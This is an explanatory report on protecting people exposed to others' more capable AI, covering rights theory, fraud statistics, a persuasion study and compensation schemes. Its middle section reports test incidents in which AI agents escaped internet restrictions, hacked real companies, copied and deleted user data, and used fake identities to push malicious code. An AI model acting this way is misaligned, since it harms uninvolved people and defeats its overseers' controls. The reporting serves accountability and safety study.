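# Protecting people from more powerful AI systems controlled by others

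## What does it mean to be exposed to someone else's more powerful AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or finding faults in software. They differ widely in ability. A few companies and governments hold the most capable ones, and most people have a weaker system or none. A person who never chose or paid for a strong system can still lose money, work, health or liberty because someone uses it on them or because it goes wrong. How to protect people in that position is a question for AI safety, law and political philosophy, which has long dealt with unequal power.

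The developer builds an AI system. The operator, who may also be the developer, runs it or directs it at a task. The person exposed to the system has a weaker one or none. That person has several possible protectors: relatives, a bank, a court, a regulator, or a government at home or abroad. Some of these protectors have strong AI systems of their own, but many do not.

The capability gap is the difference between what the strongest AI system involved can do and what the affected person's own system, if any, can do, so it need not shrink when everybody's systems improve. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures to show that capable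 systems spread. Cheaper training helps the weaker side catch up with last year's best systems, but it also increases the number of possible developers. The paper cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute (processing power) than GPT-3 used.

Access is uneven too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

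### What the gap is made of

A person can match an operator in one respect and be far behind in another. A more skilled AI system can write a more convincing letter or find a flaw that a weaker one misses. Speed is a separate advantage. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. It can go through years of bank statements while a person reads one page.

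An operator can also run as many copies of an agent as the available compute allows, while a human swindler talks to one victim at a time. Lastly, an operator may have access that the other person lacks, both to data about them and to machines, accounts and networks. Two people with the same model are still unequal if one of them owns a data centre and holds the other's records. Giving everyone the same model would therefore close the gap in skill but might leave the other gaps open.

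In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature, so differences in strength between them matter little. He reasoned that the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, and people who spend equal time applying themselves to the same things gain it equally.

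His case for government depends on this premise. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Nobody is safe in that condition, "how strong or wise soever he be". The strong therefore have the same motive as the weak to give up some of their liberty, provided others do too, and to live under a common power that can restrain them all.

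A large capability gap weakens each part of Hobbes's claim that people are roughly equal. Secret plots are harder against an operator whose AI agents watch every channel without tiring. Banding together is harder when those agents can detect it, and the operator needs fewer allies because copies of the AI do work that used to require persuading people. Equal time no longer brings equal experience if one side has a thousand copies at work and the developer trains the next version on what they encountered. Hobbes also excluded from his claim "the arts grounded upon words" and science, which he thought very few people possessed. Today's AI systems are strongest in those fields.

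The premise still holds in part, because developers and operators are human beings or groups of them, with bodies, staff, electricity bills and customers. Rivals with strong systems may also remain dangerous to one another, and so keep Hobbes's motive for making peace among themselves. But a person without such a system poses little threat to them, so something other than fear of retaliation has to restrain them from harming that person.

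### Five routes to one pensioner

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman lives on a state pension and some savings, and earns a little by keeping the books for two shops. She has a free AI assistant on her phone. The developers of the strongest systems and the data centres that run them are all abroad, so her country's inspectors have no premises to visit and its courts would have to pursue any defendant abroad.

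The first route is crime by a private user. For example, a stranger could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. He could remove its safeguards, which Bernardi and colleagues note can be cheap for a small team, and set AI agents to phone older people. One agent might imitate the voice of a woman's grandson and trick her out of her savings. Bengio and colleagues regard AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited.

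Her insurer can exploit her without breaking any law. Its system uses her payments and recorded calls to estimate how large a price increase she will accept before she leaves, then writes her renewal letter accordingly. She pays more each year than a better-informed customer would. No single event alerts her to this, and she sees nothing to report, so it is much harder to detect than the theft.

Coercion by a government differs from these cases because the government is normally supposed to protect her. Suppose her own interior ministry buys a system that reads messages, payments and travel records together. Her nephew organises a strike, and the pension office freezes her pension until he stops. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems that help a state analyse large amounts of data could also enable surveillance and social control. Even if the ministry never acts against her, it could do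 so at will, a condition philosophers call domination.

Someone else's AI could also harm her by accident. For example, a developer overseas might use a new agent inside its own company before releasing it publicly, a practice known as internal deployment. Unable to finish its task within its limits, the agent might break into outside computers, including one that handles appointments for her clinic. The clinic would lose its records and postpone her operation by two months. Something similar has already happened. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was unintended and took part in it anyway.

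The last harm is loss of livelihood. Both shops replace the pensioner with bookkeeping software, and her small income stops. Her pension is also at risk if the state funds it from contributions on wages and wages fall across the country. Großmann argues that competition and feedback between systems and institutions can cause this kind of harm even when each system behaves as intended. The pensioner's case shows how that could happen, since every system involved may have done what its operator wanted. Großmann's argument is conceptual and does not measure how large such effects are.

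Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The theft and the ministry's threat are malicious use, the clinic's lost records are a malfunction, and the lost bookkeeping work is a systemic risk. The insurer doesn't fit well in any of the three, because it wants her money but doesn't want to injure her. Sorting risks by who controls the system and what they are doing with it includes that case, and also identifies whom a protector would have to stop, sue or bargain with.

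### What others owe her

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue describes a right as a justified demand that society guarantee a person's actual enjoyment of something against the standard threats to it. He was writing about hunger and United States foreign policy. He argued against the common view that rights to food and shelter matter less than rights to physical security because they are "positive" and require others to help, while security rights are "negative" and require others only to hold back.

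Moorman (2022), in *Against the Classical Distinction Between Positive and Negative Human Rights*, follows Shue's reply step by step. Security turns out to need a great deal of positive action: police, courts, prisons, training for the people who staff them, and taxes to pay for it all. Subsistence, for its part, sometimes needs only that others leave a person's means of living alone. The useful distinction therefore lies between kinds of duty, and every basic right brings three of them:

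- to avoid depriving people of what the right protects
- to protect them from deprivation by others
- to aid those who have been deprived.

Moorman explains that under the right to an adequate standard of living, for example, others must not destroy a person's home or food supply, must protect the person against anyone who tries to, and must provide the means of living to those who lack them. In the pensioner's case, the thief has a duty not to deprive her of her savings, and arguably so does a developer who could foresee the thefts. Her bank, the police and her government have a duty to protect her. If all of them fail, someone has a duty to aid her.

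A safety net is support that reaches people after a loss, such as income support, compensation, reimbursement or insurance. It fulfils only the duty to aid. Repaying the stolen money does not stop the thief's agents from phoning the victim's neighbour, and it does nothing about the insurer's letter, which no claims office will recognise as a loss. The other two duties require prevention, meaning measures that stop a harm from happening or from reaching a person, and paying people afterwards does not cancel those duties.

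In the case of the lost bookkeeping work, the shopkeepers probably breached no duty, since a business may ordinarily change how it keeps its books. The response then has to consist mostly of aid, which may be why income support looks like a much more adequate answer to automation than to crime or coercion. Aid and protection also overlap more than the list suggests. On Moorman's reading, the duty to aid includes giving unprotected people the means to set up protection. Money can buy prevention if effective prevention is for sale at a price the person can afford.

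Human rights lawyers use a list similar to Shue's. *Legal Duties*, a text from the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), reports that most scholars and activists now divide the duties behind all human rights into respecting, protecting and fulfilling them. These categories do not settle who must act. Moorman discusses and rejects the objection that a right to aid is not a real right unless its holder can identify somebody to claim it from. In the pensioner's case, the difficulty extends to protection. Her own government owes her protection but cannot compel the developer to act. The developer's government can, but it may deny owing her anything.

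Woodward (2002) argues in *Shue on Basic Rights* that Shue's account entails a duty to establish a world government, and that the coercive power such a government needs would undermine other rights that follow from the same account. His conclusion holds only if no lesser arrangement, such as a treaty between states, could guarantee basic rights. Even if one could, people may still need protection from any protector strong enough to restrain the holders of powerful AI.

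### Where along the way to harm someone can act

Shue lists what people owe one another but doesn't specify when to step in. Bernardi and colleagues offer a timeline with five stages: a capability is developed, it spreads to users, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change which systems exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues expect these measures to become less feasible as training gets cheaper, and add three kinds of "adaptation" that take the available capabilities as given.

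The running example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, for instance by hiding staff names and addresses or by credibly threatening punishment. Defence lowers the chance that the emails work once they arrive, through training, warnings and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the harm after the criminal gets in, for instance if the company has planted false documents among the real ones.

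Shue's duty to avoid depriving people falls on whoever might deprive them, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use "avoidance" mostly for what others do to obstruct that person. Their idea of remedy is also broader than a safety net. For an attack on infrastructure, their examples include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid, as well as compensation schemes.

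A deeper difference is what counts as success. Bernardi and colleagues measure the impact at the end of the chain, and they note that a worker who lost a job to AI could end up better off, "at least financially", if compensation exceeded the old wage. On that measure, a large enough payment can cancel the impact. An official who wanted only to reduce impact at the lowest cost might reasonably pay victims and leave the operators alone. Shue's account rules that out, because the duties to avoid and to protect were owed before anybody lost anything. Bernardi and colleagues do not recommend such a policy, and they make no claim about the merits of the individual measures they list.

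Bengio and colleagues use a third vocabulary, defining societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm that general-purpose AI threatens or causes. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock beforehand, absorption keeps vital functions running during it, recovery restores them, and adaptation makes the next shock less damaging. Including resistance matters because it covers most of what Shue means by protection, yet the report's own glossary omits it and lists only absorbing, adapting and recovering.

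The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Point of action | Shue | Bernardi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and releasing the system | Avoid depriving (developer) | Separate from adaptation | Mostly separate from resilience |
| Before a harmful use | Avoid depriving (operator); protect (others) | Avoidance | Resistance |
| After the use, before the harm | Protect | Defence | Resistance or absorption |
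| After the harm | Aid | Remedy | Absorption or recovery |
| Before the next case | Protect | Another round of adaptation | Adaptation |

In the resilience scheme, unemployment insurance is an example of absorption, while insurance in general counts as adaptation because it can reward investment in safety. If that works, a safety net also helps with prevention. However, Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

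Resilience also describes systems rather than the individuals who depend on them. The pensioner's clinic may restore its records within a week and count as a success while she waits two months in pain. Attempts to measure resilience have the same limit. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country by its vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt in the longer term. A trial on Australia found gaps in medical stockpiles and in government cybersecurity practice. The trial could not establish whether the country was resilient enough, because no agreed baseline exists, and it found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. A poorer country with no AI developers of its own would probably have even less data to start from.

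## What have stronger systems already done to people who did not choose them?

Crime has the clearest official count of any route to harm in the pensioner's case. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and its 2025 figures are the first to separate out AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

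Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts these at $632 million, out of $8.6 billion lost to investment scams of every kind. Investment scams often run for a long time and take large sums from each victim, which may be why complaints mentioning AI involved about $40,000 on average, roughly twice the average for all complaints. For comparison, the complaint centre (IC3) lists losses of $929 million from romance and confidence fraud and $797.9 million from people posing as government officials.

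These FBI figures cover complaints that "reported AI-related information", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so they depend on what victims noticed and wrote down. A grandmother who still believes her grandson phoned her will not mention a cloned voice. The FBI warns that the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because a victim of a fake investment in an AI company might mention AI even if the swindler used none.

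The figures also do not show how many of these frauds would have succeeded without AI. Total reported losses rose by 26% in a year, but without an AI count for 2024, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from AI. The FBI has measured real losses to thousands of people, but the share due to AI is uncertain.

Some victims lose money a second time. ASIS International reports more than 10,500 complaints about "recovery" scams, in which fictitious law firms or officials offer to retrieve stolen cryptocurrency. The estimated losses were $1.4 billion, more than the total AI-related losses.

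### Persuasion tested against experts

The phone swindler and the insurer in the pensioner's case both need to use words to change what she does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

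In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The top debater could also win £1,000.

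The AI systems moved opinion further than any of the human groups did, beating the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and found no individual who reliably did better than the AI average.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Normally, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

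The gap in this experiment therefore came mostly from speed and volume. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for the slowed version, and the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing the inaccurate ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with the feeling that the other side had lied. This weakens the case for any protection that relies on people to spot falsehoods themselves. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand.

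In the fourth experiment, each participant had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Relative to a control conversation, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

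Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading is reassuring about elections if voters hear from such a system only once and some time before they vote. It is much less reassuring about fraud, because a thief needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money is transferred.

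The experiment demonstrates a capability, but nobody in it suffered a loss. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, the stakes were a pound at most, and the money went to charity. Persuading a pensioner to hand over her savings would be harder, and an operator would first have to reach her and hold her attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. However, the AI in the donation test used factual information about the charity's work, and a swindler would have no reason to stick to the facts.

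Hackenburg and colleagues also forecast who would gain from such systems. Influence could shift to the companies, campaigns and states that can afford the most capable models. It could also shift to developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for, even if every user had equal access. They say cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and campaigners compete with richer rivals.

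### Security tests that reached strangers

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked computers belonging to uninvolved people during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a developer or evaluator tells an agent to break into a practice target, usually with some safeguards switched off, to learn how dangerous the model could be. These accidents are better documented than anything else in this section because the organisations that ran the systems published accounts of them.

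The best-known victim is the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI models under test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model used only inside OpenAI. Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by declining to use OpenAI's products, since the model was not on sale.

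OpenAI might have prevented the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The agents had also gained access to other outside systems. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the preceding weeks, when OpenAI still had time to act on the warnings.

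The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes attacks on three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open.

In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not break into its fictional target, so it found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.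 It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

At first Anthropic blamed mainly the test set-up and found the third case somewhat reassuring, because the newest model was the one that stopped. It later withdrew much of that interpretation. In a longer assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the third case from the turning point, the research model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The assessment also reports that in the first case, Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that the company's application had 433 real users. It downloaded their email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account.

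In one of the replays, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of trials when the record was unchanged. Adding a notice from that system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, mostly limited to reading data, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A clear instruction would probably have protected those 433 people, and it would have taken almost no effort. Mythos 5 responded less well. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

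AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case in its own laboratory, during 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so they did not escape from anything. It had neither told them to deceive anyone nor forbidden it.

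In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a small open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent then altered the code, argued with him in public and used a second false account to vouch for the first.

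Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a blog report from late October, quotes Anthropic as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". By then AISI had still found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident.

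This failed attempt is the strongest evidence here that an ordinary person can withstand a more capable system. It also suggests that people can do so when they are able to check things for themselves. Demir could run the code and see what it did, regardless of who vouched for it. The participants in the persuasion experiments had only a few minutes and a stream of claims they could not easily check, which is closer to the position of a pensioner on the phone. AISI considered the margin narrow in several of its cases because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

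*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI disclosed two further escapes from its tests that summer, including a break-in at a real website.

### How long the victims waited

The people on the receiving end found out in very different ways, and some of them only months later.

| Incident | Who was affected | How they found out | Reported response |
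|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July 2026 | Hugging Face and other outside parties | Hugging Face had revoked the credentials involved before OpenAI asked it to | Joint response by the two companies, with outside security advisers |
| Three Anthropic models, from April 2026 | Three organisations, 433 users of one company's application, and the owners of 15 systems that ran the malicious package | Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, but had not reached one of them by 30 July | Help with repairs; automatic removal of the package |
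| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | An outside organisation, and one person whose details the model read | Anthropic notified the affected party after finding the case in August or later | Notification |
| AISI test, 25–28 July 2026 | An open-source maintainer, another developer, and Demir | Demir and the maintainer recognised the code as malicious; AISI and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, later notified users | Removal of material the agent had left on GitHub |

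Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI found the credentials during its own investigation, contacted Hugging Face about them, and only then learned that its agents were behind the attack. It made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

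Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. If an agent copied someone's details in April, that person would have gone about three months without a reason to change a password or watch for fraud. In the January case, the wait was at least six months. Anthropic's first search missed that case, and the company found it only while collecting more records for METR to review.

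Notification and repairs help a company with security staff more than they help a person whose private messages a model has read, because they don't restore that person's privacy. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's account mentions compensation. The individuals affected would also have had difficulty claiming it on their own, because they might never have known whom to claim from unless the operator or the company that held their data notified them.

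The number of known incidents depends on operators searching their own records, just as the fraud figures depend on victims recognising AI. If a developer never searches, it will have nothing to disclose, and people harmed by its models may not find out. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. That suggests serious incidents were rare at Anthropic, although it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan flagged. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

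The known damage from these tests is limited so far, with no sign of mass harm to the public. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports that anyone was injured or lost their savings, and the largest group of individuals they describe is the 433 application users. But the break-ins were real, and personal data was copied and at least one account was deleted. AISI's case is mostly a demonstration of capability, because the most harmful actions the agent attempted failed.

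AISI expects such behaviour could become more common as models become more capable and easier to obtain. However, it saw only a small number of events, under unusual conditions, and says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Results from Anthropic's newer models give some reason to doubt that greater capability must lead to more harmful behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But those models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world, where Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as a simulation.

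## Which harms can compensation, insurance and income support repair?

Safety nets differ in who funds them, what triggers a payment and what the claimant has to prove, and these differences determine whether the pensioner gets anything.

| Safety net | Who pays in | What triggers a payment | What the person must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income support | Taxpayers, or workers and employers through contributions | Low income, old age or loss of a job | Their income, age or work record |
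| Insurance | The people or firms at risk, through premiums | An event named in the policy | The event, its cost, and that the policy covers it |
| Compensation | Whoever caused the harm, or a fund raised by a tax or levy | A recognised injury or loss | The loss, its cause and often somebody's fault |
| Bank reimbursement | Payment firms | A fraudulent payment | That the payment was fraudulent, and sometimes that they took care |

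Income support requires the least proof of what caused a harm, and compensation usually requires the most. If two shops replace a pensioner with software, she can claim income support because her income is low, without knowing who built the software. But if a clinic loses her records and has to postpone her operation, she might have to prove that one company's AI agent lost them before she can get compensation. Insurance avoids some of that difficulty, but only if she bought a suitable policy beforehand.

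### Repaying victims of bank fraud in Britain

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, as in the call from the pensioner's supposed grandson. When a criminal makes the payment without permission, British banks fully refund the customer in more than 98% of cases, according to industry figures in Neopay (2025). People who approved the payment themselves long had weaker protection. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 they returned 68% of their customers' APP losses, while firms that had not signed returned 17%.

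These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned to assess its own rules. Since October 2024, those rules have required payment firms to reimburse eligible victims. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The bank may deduct up to £100 and need not repay more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000, but The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that the regulator lowered it after industry pushback. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims in full.

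Customers must pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took too little care, but it cannot apply this test or the £100 deduction to someone whose vulnerability made the scam much harder to resist.

If the pensioner lived in Britain and sent £6,000 to another British account, she would probably get nearly all of it back within a week. The reimbursement rules would not apply if the caller had her send the money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange.

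Firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, between October 2024 and March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That percentage excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, and they accepted only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims as reimbursable. Some of the others were ordinary disputes over goods or services, but some were real scams that the rules do not cover.

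Frontier Economics found that repayments covered 65% of all confirmed APP losses on Faster Payments after the rules took effect, up from 54% before. Faster Payments is the near-instant transfer system that carries most of these scams. Firms' rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record cases and apply the rules differently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used that ground.

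### Three years of cash in Illinois and Texas

The British scheme repays a known loss, whereas income support addresses a general shortage of money. Researchers working with the non-profit OpenResearch tested a generous form of income support in the United States. They gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month with no conditions from November 2020 to October 2023, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month.

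Participants in the study reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) were between 21 and 40, lived in parts of Texas and Illinois, and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the transfer raised it by around 40%. The two non-profit organisations that ran the payments excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing so that they would not lose that support. Response rates were unusually high, at 97% midway through and 96% at the end.

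Recipients spent the money mostly on ordinary living costs. Their measured household spending rose by at least $300 a month, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. They built up slightly more financial assets, but higher debt offset the gain.

Recipients also worked a little less than the control group. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week, and that their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their individual income, excluding the transfers, was about $1,800 a year lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents for each dollar of transfer, so households kept most of the gain. Employment still rose as the economy recovered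 from the pandemic, from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, and after the first year their mental health was no better than the control group's.

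Later papers studied the recipients' children and households. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. The transfers had no meaningful effect on most school outcomes. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on overall household stability. Other household members were more likely to take up education or training, although their combined income fell by about $1,700 a year.

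Nobody has yet shown whether any effects outlast the payments. In *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues explain how they will analyse surveys and official records up to March 2026. They added this plan to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials, in July 2026. They had begun some of the analysis by then, but the plan gives no results.

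The trial is only a partial guide to what income support could do for people displaced by AI. It took place when wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly and jobs were available to recipients who wanted them. It also had a known end date, and *On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the trial, raises the objection that people may behave differently if they expect the money for life. Recipients also became better off relative to their neighbours, which would not happen if everyone received the same payment.

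The trial may also understate the value of cash to someone who has just lost a job. The Economic Security Project argues in *Guaranteed Income* that cash has its largest and most consistent effects during disruptions such as redundancy. The organisation campaigns for such payments, but its argument is plausible. A bookkeeper about to miss her rent has a more urgent use for $1,000 than someone with a low but steady income.

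Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report*, found little evidence that temporary payments in American pilots lasting nine months to three years led people to create valuable businesses or return to education. He also doubted that such payments could end a poverty trap. Cash reliably lets people buy more of what they need, but OpenResearch cautions in its *Unconditional Cash Study* that the impact may be limited without other resources such as health care and child care.

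### Harms that money cannot repair

Safety nets are sufficient protection only if money can measure the harm. That is at least partly true of stolen savings. If the bank returns £6,000 to the pensioner, she has the same balance as before. But Frontier Economics notes that reimbursement does not remove the shame, distress and self-doubt that a scam can cause. It cites a survey in which 85% of APP fraud victims reported long-term effects.

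Money could help the patient whose operation was postponed if it arrived in time to pay another hospital. Two months later, paying her could only be a way of acknowledging that she had been in pain. Money would do even less for the 433 application users whose email addresses Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded, because paying people doesn't make their copied information private again.

Compensation can also repay a victim of coercion without undoing what the coercion achieved. Suppose the interior ministry freezes the pensioner's payments to make her nephew call off his strike. He does, and the ministry then repays every missed instalment with interest. Her finances are intact, but the ministry has stopped the strike and can do the same again. A larger payment would not change this unless it deterred the ministry, and it might not, because the ministry would be spending taxpayers' money.

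Paying for a harm afterwards is not always enough, even though, as an economist might point out, people put a price on pain and danger all the time. Workers accept risky jobs for higher wages, and courts award damages for injuries. But a worker can refuse the job or ask for more, while the pensioner never agreed to a price for her privacy or her health. If payment were always enough, anyone rich enough could take either from her without asking.

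### Losses that nobody claims for

Even a loss that money could fully repair goes uncompensated if the victim does not know about it. When an insurer raises the pensioner's premium because its system predicts she will stay, it costs her an exact sum, but she does not know she has anything to complain about. Some organisations that Anthropic's models attacked did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

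Victims can discover a fraud too late to claim. Under the British rules, a customer must report a scam within 13 months. Frontier Economics cites data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, suggesting that people take up to 18 months on average to report investment scams. Refundee's 594 cases may not be typical, and the evaluation covered too short a period to show how many people the time limit excludes. But a swindler who sends reassuring account statements for a year could leave the victim very little time to claim.

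People who know about their loss may still not get help if they don't know it exists. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the reimbursement policy, and only half of APP fraud victims asked for their money back. Income support has an advantage because a person who notices that she is poor can apply without discovering why. It still would not reach the insurance customer, whose income has not fallen.

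### When everyone loses at once

The next premise is that the fund can pay. Suppose that a million people each face a 1% chance of losing £5,000 in a given year. The average yearly bill is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £50 million.

A premium of £50 per person would cover this, before running costs. If the losses are independent, so that one person's loss doesn't make anyone else's more likely, about 10,000 people claim each year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from its average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100 people. The total bill is therefore between £49 million and £51 million in about 95% of years, which is predictable enough for an insurer to plan for.

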